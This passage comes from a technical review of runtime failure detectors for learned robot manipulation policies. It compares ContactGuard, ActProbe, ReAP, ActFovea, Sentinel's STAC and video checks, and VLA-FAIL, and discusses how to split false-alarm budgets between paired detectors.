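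Waiting for confirmation is safer when the robot is in a harmless state while it waits. In a second task, Santhanam and colleagues had a robot carry an apple-like object to a bowl, and the gripper opened only when at least three of the policy's last five commands were to open it. A single stray command therefore couldn't make the robot drop the object, and the only drawback was a slightly later release.

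### Predicting a failed grasp

A bad grasp is a frequent cause of drops, and the policy's action chunk often shows when the gripper is about to close. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, use this moment for a single check, in three steps:

1. Half a second before the planned closure, a network encodes the latest images from three cameras as a list of numbers.
2. A second network, trained on unlabelled robot recordings, predicts how those numbers will change over the next second if the robot carries out the planned actions.
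3. A linear classifier estimates from the predicted numbers, which describe the scene half a second after closure, whether the grasp will fail.

The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds, which leaves nearly half a second to stop the arm. The classifier learned from about 250 labelled grasp attempts per task.

To check whether each alarm was right, Zheng and colleagues paused the robot for five seconds and then let it finish the grasp. They ran 50 live trials for each type of object:

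| Object | Failed grasps caught | Good grasps stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% |
| Box | 100% | 25% |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% |
| Towel | 76% | 4% |

A classifier that used only the current images did worse than the forecast on all four objects. For the cup, its AUROC was 83%, compared with 96%. The method needs an event that appears in the action chunk, such as the gripper closing, so this version does not monitor for collisions on the way to the object.

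### ActProbe: disagreement and size of the planned actions

Erratic motion often shows in the actions before it has moved the arm far. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compute two numbers at every policy call:

- the mean squared difference between the actions that the previous chunk and the new chunk give for the same moments;
- the size of the new chunk, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared action values.

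Ma and colleagues' detector adds up similar signals with fixed weights to produce approximate labels, while ActProbe passes its signals to a small LSTM trained on whether each rollout succeeded. The LSTM can learn that very small actions are also a bad sign, as when the robot stalls. A direct connection also carries the current signal values to the output, so a sudden jump doesn't have to pass through the LSTM's memory first. ActProbe raises an alarm when its highest output so far exceeds a conformal threshold. Each check takes about 3 milliseconds.

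In a test with π0.5 in simulated kitchens, the LSTM raised the early AUROC on familiar tasks from 64.3% to 68.1%, and adding the direct connection raised it to 69.7%. On new tasks, the LSTM alone lowered the early AUROC from 70.5% to 69.6%, but the LSTM with the direct connection raised it to 72.1%. Using the current reading and the history together worked better than using either alone, though the differences were small.

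Huang and colleagues report that ActProbe raises alarms before a failure is visible. Their evidence is an illustrated example and an average AUROC of 75.8% on the first quarter of each rollout, across nine tests with four policies. On new tasks, the average was 9 points higher than for *SAFE*'s running sum. But they did not mark when each failure became visible, so these results don't measure how far ahead the alarms came. A good early score may also reflect a starting layout on which the policy often fails.

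The network's third input, elapsed time, could also contribute, because a quarter of a long failed rollout contains more policy calls than a quarter of a short success. This difference would also help *SAFE*'s running sum, so it affects the absolute figures more than the comparison with *SAFE*.

The test on a real humanoid robot was much less encouraging. With a detector trained and calibrated only in simulation, ActProbe classified 6 of 12 rollouts correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other. The competing methods classified at most 3 correctly on either task. But ActProbe did no better than the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, because one of them must be right on at least 6 of any 12 rollouts.

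### ReAP: the risk of the next actions

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector and a predictor in one monitor. The detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. The predictor uses the detector's description of the scene and the next ten planned actions to forecast the description after those actions, then scores the forecast with the detector's final layer. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

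The detector takes about 10 milliseconds and runs without waiting for the policy, so it can detect a tipped cup between policy calls. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call and can flag a planned movement before it starts.

ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy across four simulated tests and had the best time-weighted accuracy in each. On a real two-armed robot, its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. In one of the real examples, a cloth slipped from the gripper and the predictor raised an alarm before the detector did.

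The planned actions help the predictor. On OpenVLA, replacing them with zeros during training lowered the predictor's time-weighted accuracy from 68.3% to 52.0%. Giving the trained predictor actions from another rollout of the same task lowered its accuracy to 61.8%.

Forecast length matters much less. On π0, time-weighted accuracy was 74.5% for a one-step forecast, 75.5% for ten steps and 73.6% for thirty. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so the predictor always forecasts one step ahead for it, or 0.05 seconds at 20 steps per second.

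ReAP's alarms still came well before the failure on average. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark the onset of each failure in LIBERO-10. For the failures ReAP caught, alarms preceded this mark by an average of 8.1% of the rollout's length on OpenVLA and 4.5% on π0. In failed rollouts of 535 steps, that is about 43 and 24 steps, or 2.2 and 1.2 seconds at the same rate. A one-step forecast alone cannot explain a 43-step lead, so ReAP more likely recognizes situations in which the policy tends to fail.

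Some of these early alarms may be false. In one OpenVLA run, ReAP flagged 21 of 75 successful rollouts, or 28%. Each score had a target false-alarm rate of 15%, but either score can trigger an alarm, so the combined rate can reach 30% even if both meet their targets. On π0, ReAP flagged only 3 of 90 successful rollouts, so the shorter lead time there is more convincing.

### ActFovea: do the images, robot state and actions agree?

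If the robot's joints have moved but the camera image has not, something is wrong even if each signal looks normal alone. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's geometry and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. The monitor compares the prediction with the actual image, checks the image's timestamp, and looks for signs of delayed or repeated frames. It also checks new action chunks for sudden changes of direction or sideways drift.

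The response depends on what is inconsistent. ActFovea can repair part of an image, shift a delayed image to match the robot's position, shorten the action chunk, or stop the motion. Yu and colleagues tested it with π0 in simulation, with 2,000 rollouts per condition:

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern covering part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
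| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Drift added to the planned actions | 83.1% | 90.1% |

Without a disturbance, success stayed at about 93%, so the checks rarely interfered. For the drifting actions, simply replanning more often did almost as well, at 89.9%, but it made results worse under the other two disturbances.

When both cameras froze on an old image, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 rollouts. The robot took an average of two more small actions after detection, compared with 259 when the researchers disabled the stopping mechanism. Stopping this early could prevent the hard contact that often followed a frozen wrist camera in Suh and colleagues' simulations.

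Yu and colleagues count a rollout as a safe failure if the robot stops in time and keeps its last movements small, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid a collision. The gripper keeps its last command while the robot is stopped, so an alarm does not make it open and drop an object. The disturbances were the ones the system was designed to handle, whereas an ordinary misaligned grasp can leave images, joints and actions in perfect agreement.

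### Events without a precursor

If a person outside the camera's view bumps the arm, the images, joint readings and planned actions show no change beforehand. ReAP and ContactGuard predict the consequences of the robot's own actions, so they cannot anticipate the bump. A force sensor can detect it within milliseconds, as in Grambow and colleagues' cable task. Similarly, a cup with an invisible film of oil looks like any other cup until it begins to slide, and a touch sensor can detect the difference only then.

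Whether a monitor can predict an event depends on the sensors. A second camera that shows a person approaching could give a second or more of warning. Without such a sensor, the monitor can't warn of the contact, even with a longer memory or a better forecast. The robot can then only react quickly after contact, or move slowly and gently enough that the contact does little harm.

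## Does the kind of failure decide which score works?

Two monitors each run two detectors side by side, and in both, the detector for erratic motion accumulates evidence over time. In one of them, the detector that does better on endless retries uses only the current reading. Both findings contradict the usual pairing, which would use a score based only on the current moment for jerky, dangerous motion and an accumulating score for stalls and loops.

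### Sentinel adds up the evidence for urgent failures

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor for diffusion policies, and divides failures into two categories. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan, and the robot may hit something or knock it over. In a task-progression failure, the policy acts consistently but doesn't solve the task, for example because it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues want to catch erratic failures quickly and argue that task-progression failures can be detected later.

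The detector for erratic failures is STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. It works as follows.

1. At every policy call, sample a batch of action chunks: 256 for tasks with several good routes, 32 for simpler ones.
2. Keep the part of each chunk that covers the same future moments as the previous batch. If the policy predicts 16 actions and executes 4, the overlap is 12 actions.
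3. Compute a distance D between the old batch and the new one.
4. Add D to a running sum, and raise an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold set from successful rollouts.

One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

The similarity of two action sequences is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Suppose half the old samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the new samples split the same way, D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so variety alone doesn't count as inconsistency. If all the new samples go right, D is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If all the old samples go left and all the new ones go right, D is 2.

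Agia and colleagues give two reasons for summing. A sum detects rollouts in which D is slightly too high throughout, as with jitter, and rollouts in which the policy contradicts itself more often than usual. Both reasons concern the shape of the signal, not the urgency of the failure.

Jitter would be hard to detect from a single reading of D. In the simulated box-closing task, a rollout has up to 30 policy calls, 0.8 seconds apart. Suppose D is normally 0.05 and jitter raises it to 0.1. Each jittery reading is still far below the 0.5 that a policy produces in a good rollout when it commits to one side of an obstacle. Over 30 calls, the sum of the readings reaches 3 instead of 1.5, but with a threshold of 2, the alarm comes only after about 20 calls, or 16 seconds.

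STAC, Sentinel's detector for urgent failures, was faster than Sentinel's other detector, but nothing shows that it was fast enough to prevent a collision. When the researchers changed the size of the box, STAC's alarms came 14.7 seconds into the rollout on average, in a task with a 24-second limit. The paper doesn't mark when each failure began, so these alarms may have been prompt or late.

STAC also depends on how often the policy replans. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, STAC caught 95% of failures when the policy executed eight actions before replanning, 78% with four and 61% with two. The scene changes little between closely spaced calls, so successive batches look alike even when the policy is failing, and each comparison provides less evidence.

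### A video check that takes 14 seconds

To detect progression failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the rollout so far, at about one image per second. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes questions about the video, answers them, and decides whether the robot is still on course. The researchers ran this check twice per rollout.

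GPT-4o classified every successful rollout as a failure when it was given only the latest image of the box, but only 9% of them when it was given the video.

GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer. If the monitor sends its first query halfway through the box-closing task, at 12 seconds, the answer arrives at 26 seconds, after the task has ended. The paper's detection times leave out this delay, but GPT-4o's alarms on the box task still came after about 21 seconds. A monitor this slow can catch a stall in time only if the task is longer.

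### The category predicts STAC's success poorly

Agia and colleagues report results for several sets of rollouts, each under changed conditions that mostly produced one category of failure.

| Test | Main category | Caught by STAC | Caught by video check | Caught by the pair | False alarms: STAC, video, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box of a new size | Erratic | 99% | 77% | 100% | 6%, 9%, 13% |
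| Closing a box, other changes | Progression | 65% | 88% | 96% | 3%, 11%, 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth | Progression | 12% | 85% | 88% | 7%, 7%, 11% |
| Pushing a real chair | Erratic | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10%, 0%, 10% |

In the two progression tests combined, STAC alone caught 44% of failures, while STAC and the second detector together caught 93%, with a false alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. This is the main evidence for using two detectors.

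The pooled 44% combines two tests with very different results. In the cloth task, the policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object. Successive batches of sampled actions still agreed with each other, so STAC detected few of these failures. In the box task, the action samples were inconsistent in nearly two thirds of the failures. The categories apply to whole test sets, not individual rollouts, so some failures in the progression set may have been erratic.

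The block-pushing task doesn't fit the split either. The policy there tends to fail by getting stuck with the block in the wrong orientation, which looks like a lack of progress, though a stuck policy can still change its planned actions at every call. Yet STAC did best on this task, and was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

Most failures on the real chair were erratic, because the chair turned away as the robot pushed it, but the video check caught one more of the ten failures than STAC did. A person watching would also notice the chair rotating. With only ten failures and ten successes, a difference of one rollout means little, and a plain clock also caught all ten failures on these recordings. The guarantee on false alarms is also weak, because the researchers calibrated STAC on only ten successful rollouts. Even a threshold set at the highest of the ten sums limits false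 alarms only to 1 in 11, or 9%.

The simulated results for the pair are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used a different model for each task and an engineer with a new task wouldn't know in advance which to use. GPT-4o worked well on the box but flagged 95% of the successful cloth rollouts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked well on the cloth but flagged 65% of the successful rollouts on the resized box.

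*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the dissertation of Sentinel's lead author, concludes that specialized detectors together allow earlier and more reliable intervention than any single one. The table supports this for coverage, but the gain in timing was small on the chair, where the pair's average alarm came at 9.6 seconds and STAC's at 9.8. On boxes of a new size, adding the video check lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%, because STAC already caught nearly every failure and the video check mostly added false alarms.

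### Later tests of STAC and of video checks

Sampling hundreds of chunks at every call is too slow for most VLAs, so later researchers often test STAC in a form that needs less compute. In the ActProbe experiments, Huang and colleagues sampled one chunk per call and compared it with the previous one. On the first quarter of each rollout, for tasks left out of training, this version had an AUROC of 65% with π0, 74% with GR00T and 66% with π0.5 on short kitchen tasks. It scored higher than *SAFE*'s running sum with π0 and GR00T but lower with π0.5.

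*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most uneven results. It tested STAC, with 32 samples per call, on recordings of two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. When six methods were ranked by how well their scores separated failures from successes, STAC came first on all four groups of simulated tasks with X-VLA and last on all four with π0.5. On real tasks with X-VLA, it caught every failure in a cup-stacking task and none in the other five. Using so few samples may have contributed, since Agia and colleagues needed 256 for tasks with several good routes. But both policies had the same simulated tasks, so a list of failure types would not have predicted which policy STAC suited.

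Video checks have become faster. The comparison monitor in the Hide-and-Seek tests took 2.3 seconds per step. At that speed, a query sent halfway through the box-closing task would return with almost ten seconds left.

Speed may not be the main limit, though. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can detect anomalies in image sequences. The best accuracy was 99.6% when the anomaly was visible in a single frame, but 57.4% when each frame looked normal and only the sequence was inconsistent. Most models were close to guessing on the second kind, while people did much better on a subset of the same examples. The tests didn't cover robot failures, but a stall or a loop also consists of frames that look normal individually.

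### VLA-FAIL uses the opposite pairing

VLA-FAIL combines two low-compute detectors and raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues built it for VLAs adapted to particular tasks, and it needs no examples of failure. It added 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond policy call with π0.5 and 3 milliseconds to a 136-millisecond call with X-VLA.

LLMD, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual the policy's internal features are just before it turns them into actions. A preparatory pass over the training data gives the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, separately for each position in the action chunk. For new features f, the squared distance is

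d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, d² is the squared number of standard deviations between the new value and the mean. If the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the new value is 5, then d² is 16. The covariance matrix extends this to many features and accounts for features that normally rise and fall together. LLMD is the largest d² over all positions in the chunk.

These policies start from random noise and refine it into actions, so the features would vary between calls even for the same image. LLMD avoids this by computing the features from the same noise sample every time. Seligmann and colleagues found that the score needs no smoothing over time, so LLMD is an instantaneous score.

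ACC, or action chunk consistency, compares the new chunk with the unexecuted part of the previous one. At each call it computes

c(t) = average of |old planned position − new planned position| ÷ planned range of movement

The division makes a one-centimetre disagreement count for more during a slow, precise motion than during a fast one. The range has a minimum value, because otherwise a robot standing still would produce huge scores from tiny differences. ACC then smooths the result heavily:

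s(t) = 0.9·s(t−1) + 0.1·c(t)

Each reading loses 10% of its remaining weight with every policy call, so its weight halves after about 6.6 calls. That takes about 1.6 seconds if calls are 0.25 seconds apart, and 5.3 seconds if they are 0.8 seconds apart. A policy may also change its plan briefly in a successful rollout, and the researchers found that ACC needed strong smoothing to detect failures well. More smoothing generally improved accuracy but delayed the alarm.

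Seligmann and colleagues tested both detectors on six real tasks, setting each threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. Every rollout ran to the time limit, even after a success, so elapsed time alone could not separate failures from successes. The table shows the share of failures each detector caught in the six cases where the two differed most clearly, and leaves out the cup task.

| Task and policy | LLMD | ACC | Pair |
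|---|---|---|---|
| Putting cubes in a drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% |
| Putting cubes in a drawer, π0.5 | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| Stacking T-shaped objects, π0.5 | 53% | 35% | 66% |
| Stacking small blocks, X-VLA | 7% | 47% | 52% |
| Stacking small blocks, π0.5 | 3% | 82% | 82% |
| Toy kitchen, π0.5 | 1% | 89% | 89% |

ACC, the smoothed score, did well where the robot made rapid, jerky motions in unfamiliar situations, as in the block and kitchen tasks. LLMD, the current reading, tended to catch more failures than ACC on tasks where the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on a standard movement that didn't fit the scene. This reverses the usual pairing of smoothed scores with loops and current readings with jerky motion.

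This observation comes from watching the rollouts. Seligmann and colleagues don't label each failure as a loop or as jerky motion, or report detection rates by type. The thresholds also exaggerate some of the differences. With only 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, the conformal threshold is the highest peak score in the set, so one unusual success can raise it so far that a detector misses almost every failure. On the block task with X-VLA, LLMD caught only 7% of failures, although a comparison across all thresholds showed that its score separated failures from successes fairly well.

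LLMD also tended to raise alarms earlier. The fairest comparison is on the task with T-shaped objects and π0.5, where both scores separated failures from successes equally well. There, LLMD's alarms came about 31% of the way through the rollout and ACC's about 38%, averaging over thresholds and counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end.

### Why the pairing reverses

The reversal makes sense if we look at how the scores change rather than how the robot moves. A missed grasp may knock a cup over, leaving a scene unlike the policy's training data. The robot's motion is slow and repetitive, but the feature distance jumps at once and stays high, so waiting for more readings would add little.

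Jerky motion can produce a much less clear signal, where the plans disagree strongly at one call, agree at the next two, then disagree again. Successful rollouts contain similar disagreements when the policy changes its route, so a single high reading can't show whether the robot is failing, even if the motion looks violent.

Suppose both scores are normally 0. The table compares a threshold of 3 on the current reading with a threshold of 1 on an average that uses ACC's weights.

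| What happens | Current reading | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| Loop: the feature distance rises to 4 and stays there | Alarm at the 1st call | Alarm at the 3rd call |
| Jerky motion: the disagreement is 5 at every third call | Alarm at the 1st call | Alarm at the 7th call |
| Success: the disagreement is 5 at two successive calls | False alarm | No alarm |

For the loop, smoothing only delays the alarm. For jerky motion, the current reading is faster, but it raises a false alarm whenever a good policy changes its plan. Raising its threshold above 5 would prevent the false alarm but also miss the failure. The smoothed score separates the two because the disagreements recur in the failure and stop in the success. It needs six extra calls, which take 1.5 seconds at the short interval and 4.8 seconds at the long one.

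This agrees with detection theory, in which the current reading works better for detecting large jumps in a score and accumulated evidence works better for small or intermittent changes. The theory is about changes in the score, not the physical events behind them, such as collisions or stalls. The common rule also assumes that a sudden failure makes the score jump and a slow failure makes it rise slowly. The two monitors show that either part of this assumption can be wrong.

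A loop can leave the policy's features close to the training data, for example when the gripper closes beside an upright cup again and again. LLMD then stays low, and ACC does too if every attempt follows the same plan. Seligmann and colleagues list confident stopping and ignored instructions among the failures that both detectors can miss, and suggest adding a vision-language model to catch them. Detecting such a failure requires a score that measures task progress, and the evidence for that score builds up slowly.

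Urgency still matters when deciding how to handle the delay that smoothing adds. If jerky motion requires a smoothed score but a delay of several seconds is too long, the engineer can accept more false alarms, slow the robot down at the first high reading, or add a force sensor. Switching to the current reading just because the failure is dangerous would bring back the false alarms that smoothing removed.

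### Dividing one false-alarm allowance between two detectors

Sentinel and VLA-FAIL both raise an alarm if either detector does. Agia and colleagues chose this rule because it needs no failure data to weigh the detectors against each other, and because a slow detector and a fast one can run independently. It also adds up false alarms:

false alarms of the pair = false alarms of A + false alarms of B − cases where both raise one

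When either detector can raise an alarm, two detectors with false-alarm rates of 5% each can have a combined rate of up to 10%. If their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. It stays at 5% only if both detectors flag the same successful rollouts.

In practice, few successes triggered both detectors in a pair. On the resized box, STAC flagged 6% of successes, the video check 9% and the pair 13%, so only about 2% triggered both. With π0.5 on the drawer task, ACC flagged 25%, LLMD 12% and the pair 33%. Each detector there had a 5% target and exceeded it on its own, so splitting that 5% between them would not have been enough to bring the pair down to 5%. Pairing is useful when detectors catch different failures, but such detectors also tend to flag different successes, so their false alarms add up.

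The simplest remedy is to fix the total false-alarm rate first, then divide it between the scores. The earlier example of a 100-step rollout split a 5% rate equally between the current reading and the CUSUM. The table compares that split with two unequal ones.

| Share for current reading, CUSUM | Thresholds | One-step spike of 4 caught at once | Average delay for a lasting shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
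| 4%, 1% | 3.35 and 12.5 | 74% | 47 steps |
| 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.48 and 10.8 | 70% | 40 steps |
| 1%, 4% | 3.72 and 9.9 | 61% | 36 steps |

If the urgent failure causes a brief spike, the current reading should get the larger share. It then detects 4 percentage points more of the spikes than with an equal split, but the CUSUM takes 7 steps longer to detect the small shift. That delay may be acceptable if the slow failure is a harmless stall.

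If the urgent failure causes a small lasting shift, as jitter can, the larger share of the allowance should go to the CUSUM. The CUSUM then raises its alarm 4 steps sooner, but the current reading catches 9 percentage points fewer of the brief spikes. For a jump of 4 that lasts, the current reading's average wait rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 steps, or somewhat more if successive readings are correlated, because every step gives it another chance to detect the jump. A monitor like VLA-FAIL could therefore give most of the allowance to ACC, its detector for jerky motion, and still catch loops quickly whenever they produce a large jump in LLMD.

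The smaller a score's share of the allowed false-alarm rate, the more calibration rollouts it needs. A conformal threshold needs at least 19 successful rollouts for a 5% false-alarm rate, 39 for 2.5%, and 99 for 1%. The VLA-FAIL tests used 20, which is too few even for an equal split.

Joint calibration avoids this. It treats the pair as one detector:

1. On one group of successful rollouts, find a typical high value for each score, a for detector A and b for detector B.
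2. For each rollout in a second group, divide A's highest score by a and B's highest score by b, and keep the larger of the two results.
3. Set a conformal threshold m on these numbers, as for a single score.
4. Raise an alarm when A's score exceeds m × a or B's score exceeds m × b.

Each rollout again contributes a single number, so the guarantee covers the pair however much the detectors overlap. The second group needs only 19 rollouts for a 5% target. A smaller value of a lowers A's threshold and gives A a larger share. If the first group is small, the shares may differ from those intended, but the limit on the total still holds. When the detectors often flag the same successes, this method allows lower thresholds than a fixed split, which assumes no overlap.

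FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, which also limits false alarms. If the two detectors' false alarms are independent, each could flag 22% of successes and the pair would flag only about 5% (0.22 × 0.22). But STAC caught 12% of failures in the cloth task, so a pair that included it could have caught at most 12%.

None of these methods works directly for Sentinel's video check, because it returns a verdict and not a score. The check flagged 9% of successes on the resized box, so no threshold for STAC could have brought the pair's combined false alarm rate below 9% unless the check itself became more reliable. In the cloth task, Agia and colleagues gave Claude three differently worded prompts, one with a video of a successful rollout and another with images of the finished task, and took the majority verdict. False alarms fell from 16% to 7%, and the share of failures caught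 rose from 79% to 85%, but each verdict took three queries.
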